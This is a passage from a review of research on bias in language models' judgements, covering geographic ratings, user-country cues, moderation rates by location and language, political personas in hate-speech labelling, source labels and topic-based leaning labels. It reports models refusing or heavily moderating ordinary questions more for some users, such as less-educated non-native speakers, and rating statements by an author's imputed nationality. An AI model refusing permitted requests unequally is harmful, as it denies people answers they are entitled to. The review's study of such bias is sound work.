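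The score combines how consistently a model ranks poorer places lower with how far apart its ratings are, so a score near zero can hide a consistent ranking. If the ratings in the example were ten times closer together, the score would shrink to −0.05, but the ranking would stay the same.

GPT-6 Luna is a real example of this. In a test on 500 of the places, identified by name, its intelligence ratings had a correlation of −0.62 with infant mortality, but it rated almost everywhere about 5.0, so MAD was only 0.10. Multiplying these by its answer rate of 0.88 gives a score of −0.05. Jev had a correlation of −0.90, a MAD of 0.70 and an answer rate of 1, so its score was −0.63. Luna is clearly better for an application that displays the ratings. Its advantage is much smaller than the scores suggest if the application sorts places and keeps the top of the list, because tiny differences in the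 ratings still determine which places are kept.

### Where the bias comes from

The table gives the scores for the full description. It also includes two of the chat models from the 2024 study for comparison, with the signs of their scores reversed to match.

| Model | Intelligence | Work ethic | Morality | Likability | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (language model) | −0.50 | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
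| Perplexity Decider (from Qwen) | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| GLiDE-27B (from Qwen) | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.28 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B (language model) | −0.73 | −0.48 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| KnowLine-31B (from Gemma) | −0.84 | −0.79 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Sieve-31B (from Gemma) | −0.68 | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
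| Jev | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | −0.01 | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| Gemini Pro (2023) | −0.54 | −0.63 | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.36 |

Wongso and colleagues conclude that decision models inherit most of their bias from the language models they are built on. The Qwen family supports this well, since both of its decision models score close to Qwen on most topics. Gemma, however, was nearly unbiased on attractiveness and morality, while the two decision models built on it were not, so the extra training may have added bias. Part of the difference could also come from the measurement, because Gemma has no decision head and the researchers had to label the 100 ratings with letters and read off the probability of each letter.

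There is little sign of progress since 2023. On intelligence, five of the six decision models scored worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored −0.33. This comparison slightly favours GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the 2024 scores used the single most probable rating instead of the weighted average. With the weighted average, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored about −0.39, still better than all five.

Jev's correlation for intelligence stayed between −0.72 and −0.90 when Wongso and colleagues rephrased the question, shortened the scale or reversed it, so the wording of the question did not explain the result. Luna's results were less consistent. When they reversed the scale, its correlation almost disappeared for place names, and it refused 61% of the questions that gave coordinates, up from 10%.

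The set-up pushes models towards making distinctions, because the prompt asks for a rating relative to all other places and the open decision models cannot refuse. They could still have given every place the same rating, but their ratings varied.

How models rate wealthy countries depends on the question. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models associated Western industrial countries with credibility, but judged powerful countries more harshly, Western or not, when asked about breaches of international law.

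### When a location is relevant

GeoDecisions also includes a task where location should affect the answer: identifying species from photos. A photo of a bird may fit two species, only one of which lives where the photo was taken. Adding the coordinates to the prompt raised the open decision models' accuracy on this task by 5.4 to 7.0 percentage points.

The decision models gained far more accuracy when Wongso and colleagues left the coordinates out of the prompt and used a second model to account for location. This second model, trained on where people had observed each species, gave a probability for every option, which they multiplied by the probability based on the photo. For example, if the photo gives two species probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the location gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.06 and 0.36. These rescale to 0.14 and 0.86, so the answer changes to the second species.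 This method raised accuracy by about 13 points on one set of species photos and 26 on another. Decision models therefore made poor use of coordinates when these were good evidence, even though the same kind of information shifted their ratings of people's character.

### The user's country in a profile

Chatbot services often add a user's country to the prompt so that answers on topics such as tax or the weather fit that country. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested what happens when the request has nothing to do with location. They gave five models 100 such requests, including one for a metaphor about time, and repeated each with 193 countries. The country appeared in a short user profile before the request, in the system prompt (the service's standing instructions to the model), or in both. The table gives the share of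 replies that mentioned the country.

| Model | System prompt | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |

When the prompt named no country, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model. When asked for the metaphor on behalf of a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B wrote that time is a tide there.

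The exact rates are uncertain. Col and Chan searched the replies for the country's name or a longer word from it, so they missed a reply that mentioned only Bishkek to a user in Kyrgyzstan. But their system prompt told the model to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged local references. The paper's figures for Llama with the profile alone are also inconsistent, because the 1,714 mentions it reports would be 8.9% of 19,300 replies, not 22.3%.

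When the location field contained the word "Unknown", Llama sometimes treated it as the name of a place and wrote about "the kingdom of Unknown". Col and Chan counted the replies containing "Unknown" and put the rate at 0.48 to 2.86%, or 12 to 72 times the rate with no location. The size of the effect is unclear, because they counted country names instead for the baseline.

Col and Chan fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on examples in which the same neutral reply followed every country, but this did not remove the behaviour. Llama's rate went from 13.7% to 13.6% and Qwen's from 12.8% to 12.9%. Piot and colleagues had more success when they trained Llama to resist national personas in hate-speech detection, though their training also taught it the correct labels.

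These figures describe generated text, not verdicts. Setting a story in Kenya because the user lives there is not a judgement, and a decision model writes no text in which a country could appear. The experiment does show that models use a country in the user's profile when the request gives them no reason to. The same profile may also affect verdicts, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

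*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) added short biographies of users to factual questions. A Claude model of the time refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 0.03% for GPT-4 and 1.83% for Llama 3. Country of origin had a larger effect for users with little education, so a test that varies only the country may miss part of the problem.

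A test of verdicts would also have to distinguish the user's country from any country in the request. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures refusals by 24 models, puts the user's country in the system prompt and the target country in the request. It tests combinations of user and target countries from several groups, so the two effects can be estimated separately.

Answers can also favour one country's norms when the question specifies no location. In *Location Not Found* (2026), models answering such questions in various languages gave the correct local answer but added unrequested American norms in 17.5% of replies.

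### Requests sent from twelve countries

A service can also infer a user's location from the network address of the request. Unlike a cue, this leaves the user's prompt unchanged, so any effect must come from the service around the model. The service might add the location to the prompt without showing the user, or filter requests before they reach the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of such a filter in Qwen3 Max, which returned error codes instead of replies to some sensitive prompts.

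The largest study of network location is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. They collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models to statements and questions about politics, religion, sex, hate and dangerous acts. The full set had 1,118 items, many specific to one of 12 countries, and they translated it into 13 languages. They ran some models on their own servers and reached the others through virtual private networks (VPNs), which made each request appear to come from one of the 12 countries.

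The researchers measured the share of replies that were "moderated", which covers outright refusals and what they call soft moderation, such as evasion, heavy disclaimers and false information. The soft category is broad enough to include a reply that disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society and explained why, which many readers would consider a direct answer.

Requests from Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0%, against an average of 29.8%. This gap is small and may be due entirely to which models were available there, rather than to how any model treats Russians. OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable in Russia, so its figure comes from Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Only DeepSeek worked in Cuba and Iran. Across the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 38.4% of its replies and GPT-4.1 moderated 20.6%. Even if each model's rate were the same in every country,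 a country with both models would average 29.5% and one with only Claude would average 38.4%.

Comparing locations within one model avoids this problem. In the most striking case, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of its replies to items about German politics when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. Location could explain this gap, but the design does not rule out two other explanations.

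The rates may differ because the locations received different items. For each country and topic, Lipphardt and colleagues used ten fixed items and up to ten more drawn at random. The differences could also be due to chance, since they sent each request only once and picked out this case because it varied so much. Each location's rate rests on roughly 250 replies, but these are translations of only about 20 items, so a few provocative ones could shift the rate considerably. Sending identical items from every location several times would show whether either explanation is correct.

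The evidence for an effect of language is better, because the models received each chosen item in every language. They moderated 33.8% of replies to Zulu prompts, 27.6% to German and 22.4% to Portuguese. Poor machine translation could account for some of the difference. The paper's abstract gives soft moderation rates of 14.3% for German and 24.9% for Zulu as an example of "geographic variation", but this is a comparison of languages, not places. *R1dacted* (2025) also found a large difference between languages. Its researchers translated 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model had censored in English, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but only 61.2% in Farsi.

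DeepSeek's online service moderated 47% of its replies to the items about China, while the other online models averaged 20%. This comparison concerns the content of the countries' question sets, not the user's location.

In their conference slides, Lipphardt and colleagues describe the effect of the user's location as small, that of the prompt's language as large, and those of the question and the choice of model as the largest. This ranking fits the results better than the paper's abstract does. In one test, they also stated the user's location in prompts to Qwen 2.5, run on their own servers, and found no significant change in how often the model moderated its replies.

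## Judging under an assigned political identity

A political persona can be a single sentence placed before the post, such as "Suppose you are a person of conservative political orientation". It can also be a description of a character whose politics the model has to infer.

Researchers use political personas for two main purposes. Recruiting liberals and conservatives to label the same posts is expensive, and personas might provide a similar range of opinion cheaply. Personas also let researchers test how easily a model's judgements become politically slanted, and whether the usual accuracy figures would show it.

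### How the Queensland study chose its personas

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) ran a test of the second kind at the University of Queensland. They first had six models play characters from PersonaHub, a collection of 200,000 short synthetic character descriptions, and respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. The answers give each character a position on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian.

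For each model, the researchers picked 100 personas from each of the four quadrants, favouring those far from the centre on both axes. They also picked the 200 furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right, whatever their social position.

This method defines a persona's politics by the model's answers, which don't always match the persona's description. The libertarian left quadrant included a graduate student who organises protests, but also a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. Differences between quadrants may therefore partly reflect occupation or temperament. Each model also had its own set of personas, so comparisons between models are inexact.

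Three of the models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, read only text. The other three, Idefics3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, also read images. All six date from 2024 or early 2025. The text models judged 10,000 posts from Hate-Identity, a dataset of hateful and harmless posts, and the image models judged 458 memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset. The text models also judged 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all labelled hateful in the dataset.

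The prompt required the model to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content", so a model that showed no political differences would arguably have failed to follow the instruction.

### Stable accuracy, different labels

The table gives accuracy with the base prompt, average accuracy with the quadrant personas, and the share of hate labels for each quadrant. All figures are percentages.

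| Model | Accuracy, base prompt | Accuracy, personas | Authoritarian right | Authoritarian left | Libertarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 77.4 | 78.7 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 78.0 | 78.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.8 | 81.3 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| Idefics3-8B (memes) | 61.6 | 61.2 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
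| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (memes) | 63.8 | 57.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (memes) | 72.1 | 71.0 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 45.1 | 53.2 |

Assigning personas changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and macro-F1 by 17, and with personas the model labelled hardly any memes hateful. Civelli and colleagues call the changes negligible in all six models, which does not fit the Qwen2.5-VL-7B results.

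Every model except Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled its largest share of items as hateful when given libertarian left personas. The gap between the highest and lowest quadrants was 2 to 5 points on text and reached 8 points on memes.

Llama 3.1-70B's libertarian left personas caught 83.5% of the hateful posts, and its authoritarian right personas caught 73.8%. The reported figures imply that, over 10,000 posts, the left personas caught about 210 more hateful posts but also labelled about 310 more harmless ones hateful. The additional false positives offset the additional correct detections, so accuracy differed by only one point.

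### Model size and political agreement

Civelli and colleagues also calculated kappa between pairs of personas on the same model. On Hate-Identity, Llama 3.1-70B averaged 0.88 for two personas from the same quadrant and 0.84 for two from different quadrants. The 8B version averaged 0.84 and 0.83. The gap was 0.63 standard deviations for the larger model and 0.16 for the smaller one. Qwen2.5-VL showed the same pattern on memes, with a gap of 0.37 for the larger model and 0.07 for the smaller one.

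These comparisons suggest that larger models distinguish political personas more sharply, although they cover only two model families. The significance tests add little evidence because 400 personas form 79,800 pairs, and with that many pairs even a trivial gap would be statistically significant.

The assigned persona affected labels much more on political posts. Llama 3.1-70B gave the same label under all 400 personas to 58% of the Hate-Identity posts, but to only about 4% (25 of 688) of the posts attacking political groups. On the political posts, average agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between personas on the same political side and 0.41 between left-wing and right-wing personas.

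### Protecting their own side

The political posts attack four groups on the left (liberals, communists, Democrats and left-wingers) and three on the right (right-wingers, Republicans and conservatives). The table gives the percentage of posts the personas labelled hateful, as a simple average over the groups on each side.

| Model | Left personas, attacks on the left | Left personas, attacks on the right | Right personas, attacks on the left | Right personas, attacks on the right |
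|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7 | 54.7 | 43.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.8 | 44.2 | 39.0 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 66.1 | 57.5 | 49.1 | 68.5 |

With the smallest model, left personas labelled more posts hateful than right personas did, whichever side the posts attacked. With the two larger models, personas on each side were stricter than their opponents about attacks on their own side. The right personas of Llama 3.1-70B favoured their own side by 19 points and its left personas by 9. Some of this difference could come from the posts, since attacks on one side may be more plainly hateful than attacks on the other. Civelli and colleagues give no base-prompt result for these posts, so we can't tell which personas moved further from the model's usual labels.

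In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), lead researcher Gianluca Demartini describes a risk that language models will lean towards certain perspectives when they moderate content. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that assigning a model a persona can give its moderation a partisan slant that measuring accuracy does not reveal. However, the prompt asked for the persona's biases, and the study did not measure the political slant of a model without a persona.

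### Adopting an identity or learning of a verdict

In "Hate Personified", Masud and colleagues tested political identities with both of their types of persona prompt. They either told the model to adopt an identity or said that a person with that identity had already annotated the post. The table shows the percentage of posts the model labelled as hateful.

| Cue | GPT-3.5: liberal | GPT-3.5: independent | GPT-3.5: conservative | FlanT5-XXL: liberal | FlanT5-XXL: independent | FlanT5-XXL: conservative |
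|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model adopts the identity | 53 | 50 | 47 | 29 | 29 | 26 |
| Such a person called the post hateful | 63 | 65 | 63 | 52 | 58 | 53 |
| Such a person called the post non-hateful | 53 | 48 | 56 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When GPT-3.5 adopted the assigned identity, it labelled more posts hateful as a liberal than as a conservative, which broadly matches the Queensland results. The evidence is thin, because GPT-3.5 judged only 500 posts and the 6-point gap is about 30 of them. Some other identities made a larger difference. GPT-3.5 labelled 46% of posts hateful as a man and 58% as a non-binary person, and 43% as an irreligious person and 55% as a follower of Judaism.

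GPT-3.5's agreement with the majority label (kappa) was 0.61 as a liberal and 0.48 as a conservative, compared with 0.52 for the base prompt. As a conservative, it labelled about the right number of posts hateful (the closest share to the dataset's 45%), but more often chose the wrong posts.

When the prompt instead said that somebody had called the post hateful, that person's politics made almost no difference to GPT-3.5's labels. When the prompt said the person had called the post non-hateful, GPT-3.5's share of hateful labels fell by 7 to 17 percentage points, and FlanT5-XXL labelled almost no posts hateful.

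In some of the tests on other languages, the influence of a reported verdict did depend on the identity of the person who gave it. When told in an English prompt that a lower-caste person had called a Hindi post hateful, GPT-3.5 labelled 77% of posts hateful, compared with 1% when told that the person had called it non-hateful. For an upper-caste person, the shares were 53% and 19%. Native German speakers' verdicts likewise influenced the labels for German posts more than non-native speakers' verdicts did. GPT-3.5 may have treated these identities as a sign that the person was well placed to judge.

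### Comparing personas with real annotators

Neither study compared political personas with people who hold those politics. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset that allows this comparison. It contains about 136,000 labels from 8,472 people who had stated their ideology, race, religion and other traits. For every label, the researchers gave Solar, an open model with about 10 billion parameters, the annotator's profile and the post that person had labelled.

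They then compared the labels of annotators with and without a given trait, across 1,950 combinations of trait and target of hate. Human labels differed significantly in 900 combinations and Solar's in only 65. In the 36 combinations where both differed, the human and model differences were essentially uncorrelated in size and direction (r = −0.11). Three other small models gave similar correlations.

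The contrast between 900 and 65 may be exaggerated. Each person labelled about 17 posts, but the test treated every label as independent, so a few unusually strict people could make a small group look different. Solar also received many traits at once, which might have diluted the effect of each, although prompts with fewer traits changed its verdicts even less.

Other personas have changed labels far more. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four small models the 16 personality types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire. On posts that were either hateful or merely offensive, Qwen2.5-7B gave opposite labels 63% of the time under two types that differ in a single trait. The personas may not be realistic, though. In a survey of 293 people, those with "feeling" types tended to label more posts hateful, whereas in the models the "thinking" trait increased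 confidence that a post was hateful. The survey used only 20 posts, so the human pattern is uncertain.

The most direct evidence on politics comes from *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026), which used the same dataset as Giorgi and colleagues. It compared strong liberals with strong conservatives on 96 comments that both groups had labelled. The majority labels of the two groups had a kappa of 0.81. When three models were given the two identities, the personas agreed far less than the people did, with a kappa of 0.21 for Llama 3.1-8B, 0.33 for Mistral Nemo and 0.40 for Qwen3-14B.

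The Queensland study also tested Llama 3.1-8B, and the model's personas from different quadrants had an average kappa of 0.83 on general posts. The same model can therefore look highly polarised or barely polarised, depending on the posts and how the prompt describes the persona.

Two personas can also agree with each other about as often as people do and still label the wrong posts. Nemo's male and female personas had a kappa of 0.68 with each other, close to the 0.65 for real men and women, and Piot and Parapar suggest that this may make Nemo the best-calibrated option. But in another of their tests, each persona's agreement with the labels of the opposite sex was slightly below zero, which is no better than chance.

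### Where the exaggeration comes from

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) traced similar exaggerations to post-training. They tested 23 open models with profiles that listed gender, age, race and education, but not politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did. Telling post-trained models to judge as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

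The researchers compared versions of 11 of the models from before and after post-training. Profiles moved the models' ratings closer to those of every group in the main comparison before post-training, but further from those of Black, Asian and female annotators afterwards. Profiles did not help larger models more than smaller ones. If the same is true of politics, the sharper political divisions in the larger Queensland models are not evidence that those models represent liberals and conservatives better.

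Some prompts do help. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of eight annotator traits on a toxicity dataset. Giving Mistral-7B the annotator's political affiliation and LGBTQ status raised its agreement with the annotators from 0.28 to 0.32, on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. This was the best of 255 combinations for that model, so part of the gain may be luck. No model did best with all eight traits. On offensiveness, three of the five models did best with no traits.

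Demographic traits may carry limited information. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues examined about 220,000 labels of offensive language. Factors such as the difficulty of the text and the annotator's general sensitivity explained more of the variation in how well models matched people than demographic traits did.

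### Predicting a group's opinion

Piot and Parapar also asked each persona to predict how the opposite group would judge a comment. When Llama's conservative persona predicted liberals' labels instead of giving its own, its agreement with liberals rose from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.46. The liberal persona's agreement with conservatives barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51. Agreement did not reliably improve for Nemo and Qwen3.

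*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for using models in this way. The researchers asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with labels from at least 50 members of each group. One model estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

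This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's answer counts as either 100% or 0%, so it is always far from 60%. Its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and averaging four independent answers reduces this to 0.06. A model that estimated 36% would be off by 24 points, but its squared error of 0.058 would still be slightly lower than that expected from the four women's average.

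Models may therefore give a reasonable rough estimate of a large group's average opinion when the alternative is to ask only a few people, but none of these studies has shown this for political groups. Amin and colleagues also found that humans can still do better at predicting how one group's judgement differs from another's, which is what a platform would want to know about liberals and conservatives.

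Even if political personas don't resemble real people, a platform could use them for the more modest task of choosing which posts to send to human moderators. It could send those on which the model's verdict changes with the persona in the prompt. The platform would still have to ask conservatives and liberals themselves whether they consider a decision fair.

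## Political labels on the source and political content in the text

A persona puts a political identity into the instructions. A prompt can also be political because of a source label, which identifies who wrote the text, or because the text itself is about a divisive subject. Either can affect the model's verdict even if nobody has asked it to take a side.

### The same statements with different authors

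Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of source labels on four models from late 2024 and January 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model first wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, renewable energy and Taiwan's sovereignty. All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements, from 0% (complete disagreement) to 100% (complete agreement).

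Every model rated every statement ten times, once without a source and once with each of nine source labels. Four labels attributed the statement to a person, either unspecified or from China, France or the US. The other five attributed it to a language model, either unspecified or one of the four in the study. This produced 192,000 ratings.

Without a source label, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rating model and writing model. In the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale concludes that there is no war of ideologies between models, but the ratings only partly support this. The models wrote the statements when asked for "the right position to hold", which tends to produce moderate answers. The study therefore shows that models accept one another's moderate positions, but not how they would judge a fiercely partisan post.

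The models also disagreed more about Taiwan, the most contested topic. DeepSeek's agreement averaged 92% for statements it had written and 56% for those by Grok 2. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found much higher refusal rates in models developed in China than in models from elsewhere, another difference that ratings of mild statements would not show.

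When the label named a person from China, average agreement across all topics fell in all four models, with the largest drop in DeepSeek (6.2 percentage points). On the three international politics topics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant, although o3-mini's smaller one was. The test compares the order of the ratings rather than their averages, so a few very low ratings may account for most of Mistral's drop.

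Naming a language model as the author had much less effect. Compared with no label, it lowered average agreement by 0.9 points for Mistral, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.3 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. Spitale calls this a "built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is strong wording for a change of less than one point. The label "a person" also slightly lowered agreement in the same three models.

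### A mismatch with the expected opinion

Germani and Spitale give examples in which one statement received very different ratings.

| Position of the statement | Rater | Rating for "a person" | Rating with a nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is an independent state | DeepSeek | 85% | 0% (China) |
| The media should be free from government control | DeepSeek | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Support for Ukraine and condemnation of Russia | DeepSeek | 95% | 15% (China) |
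| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (US) |

The models also had to explain each rating. DeepSeek rejected the Taiwan statement, saying that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 objected that the healthcare statement did not fit the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models assume people share their government's position, and rate a statement lower when it departs from that position. They suggest that the models may have learned this association from their training text, or that post-training may have rewarded official positions on sensitive subjects.

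The results for other topics fit this explanation. Naming a Chinese author made no visible difference to ratings of statements about the environment. On Gaza, DeepSeek's and Mistral's agreement was about one point higher when the author was Chinese, and between one and two points lower when the author was American. A Chinese author therefore does not lower agreement on every topic. A more direct test would include statements that defend the Chinese government's positions, since naming a Chinese author should raise agreement with them if the explanation is right.

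The examples in the table are less certain than the averages. Each model rated a statement only once per label, so the study can't show how much a single rating would vary if the label stayed the same. Random variation should mostly cancel out in the averages for international politics, which cover 600 statements.

### When the author is evidence

Whether a source label should affect a verdict depends on the question. If a model has to judge whether a factual claim is true and can't check it, the source's record is relevant. If 95% of one outlet's reports turn out to be correct and 60% of another's, the same unconfirmed report deserves more belief when it comes from the first.

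Models seem to contain a good deal of information about such records. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, asked three open models to rate 27 American and 20 German news outlets for credibility and political bias. The prompts gave each outlet's name and country but none of its articles. The ratings closely matched those of experts at Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Some of this agreement may come from memorised ratings, since one of the models, GPT-OSS, mentioned a rating organisation in 1.8% of its explanations.

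Relying on an outlet's name also has risks. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, warn that AI search engines may give particular outlets disproportionate influence over what people read.

There is much less reason to consider the source when judging whether one agrees with a text. An argument for Taiwan's independence is equally good whoever makes it, and the model can read the whole argument. Even as evidence about the author, the label gives little reason for a lower rating, since someone who publicly contradicts their own government may be taking a risk, which is a reason to think they are sincere.

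There is an exception when the author's identity changes what the text means. "Our healthcare system should be public" is about a different system if the writer is American rather than French. Grok 2 may have read the statement as a proposal for the US, but it objected that the proposal did not match the existing American system. That is true of any proposal for reform and is not a reason for complete disagreement.

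The University of Zurich advises users to run a prompt both with and without the source.

### Reading a political leaning from the topic

A model can also draw political conclusions from a text that names no author. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) presents an online tool of the same name that uses GPT-4o to label articles from ten large news publishers, including Fox News and The New York Times, on a five-point scale from Democrat to Republican. When the developers asked the model to explain its labels, they found that it associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued.

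An article in favour of shorter prison sentences could therefore get a Republican label just because it is about crime. Similarly, a publisher that ran more crime stories than another would look more Republican, even if both covered every subject in the same way.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their tool with The Wall Street Journal, whose coverage might appear to lean Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment and reproductive rights. The newspaper may lean that way, but a model that relied only on the topic would produce the same pattern.

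The tool's definition of political leaning may contribute to the problem. It covers how far an article aligns with the "viewpoints, policies, or concerns" of either party. If crime is a particular concern of Republicans, this definition gives some reason to take the topic into account.

Wang and colleagues report the association as a limitation of their tool but don't measure how often it affects a label. Their human reviewers might miss it, because they check whether GPT-4o's answer looks reasonable instead of labelling the article independently. The researchers consider differences between articles about the same event, a comparison that keeps the topic constant, more informative than individual labels.

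### Testing whether tone affects the label

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested whether a more positive tone towards a topic causes people and models to label an article as more left-wing or right-wing. The study covered 9,830 articles from AllSides, a website whose experts label US news left, centre or right. Chatterjee used Llama 3.3-70B to score the sentiment towards each topic in an article, then compared the experts' labels with those from Llama, GPT-4o-mini, and a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on 2,000 expert labels.

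Simply comparing articles that praise Donald Trump with articles that criticise him would be misleading, because the two groups may also cover different topics. Chatterjee used a method called double machine learning to reduce this problem. It has three steps:

1. One algorithm predicts an article's political label from the list of topics it covers.
2. Another algorithm predicts the article's sentiment towards Trump from the same list.
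3. Subtracting each prediction from the actual value leaves the part that the topics do not explain. The method then tests whether the two remaining parts rise and fall together.

For example, suppose left is coded as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2. An article's topics predict a label of 1.2 and a sentiment towards Trump of −0.3, but its actual label is 2 and its actual sentiment is +0.1. The article is 0.8 further right and 0.4 more favourable to Trump than its topics suggest. If this happens consistently across many articles, favourable coverage of Trump appears to move the label to the right. Chatterjee estimated the effects for the 20 most common topics together, so that an effect of sentiment towards one topic would not be attributed to sentiment towards another.

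Six topics had a statistically significant effect on the labels from all four sources. The table shows how far the average label moved when sentiment rose by one standard deviation. Positive numbers are shifts to the right.

| Topic | Experts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
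| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |

All the effects are small. The largest, Llama's for Trump, is about a tenth of the distance from centre to right. For Trump, the effect is 2.0 times the experts' for GPT-4o-mini and 2.5 times for Llama. For the other five topics, the models' effects are between 1.1 and 1.5 times the experts'. Chatterjee concludes that models without extra training exaggerate the experts' effects two- to threefold, but among these topics that is true only of Trump.

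Fine-tuning brought GPT-4o-mini's effects close to the experts' on most topics. In an earlier version of the study with only 1,265 articles, Chatterjee grouped related topics together, found no significant effect in the experts' labels, and suggested that fine-tuning had taught GPT-4o-mini a false shortcut. In the larger sample, the experts' labels depend on tone too, so the earlier version probably had too little data to detect this.

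Calling these effects causal still requires the strong assumption that no factor outside the analysis affects both the tone and the label. The publisher could easily be such a factor, and Chatterjee did not control for it. A right-wing publisher may praise Trump and also use other right-wing language, and annotators may be responding to that language. The effects on Llama's labels may also be overestimated, because Llama measured the sentiment too. If it misread a neutral article as favourable to Trump, it might label the article right-wing for the same reason.

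The study does not test whether models judge an article by its topic, because its method removes the influence of topics before analyzing tone. The results therefore do not rule out the Media Bias Detector's problem.

### Placing articles on a left–right scale

Newer models also have trouble matching the AllSides labels. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine models 12,000 articles, a third from each category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 48.0% of its labels correct, followed by GPT-5 with 47.5%. Random guessing would get 33% right, and the open model Ministral 3 barely exceeded that.

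The commercial models labelled far too many articles as centre. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models less likely to label anything partisan, but they did not test this.

The scores depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a macro-F1 of 50 in Chatterjee's study, while Claude reached 46 in this one. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 72. Models may therefore score low partly because they don't draw the line between centre and either side where AllSides does, and the position of that line is partly a matter of convention.

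### Opinions, misreadings and unequal rules

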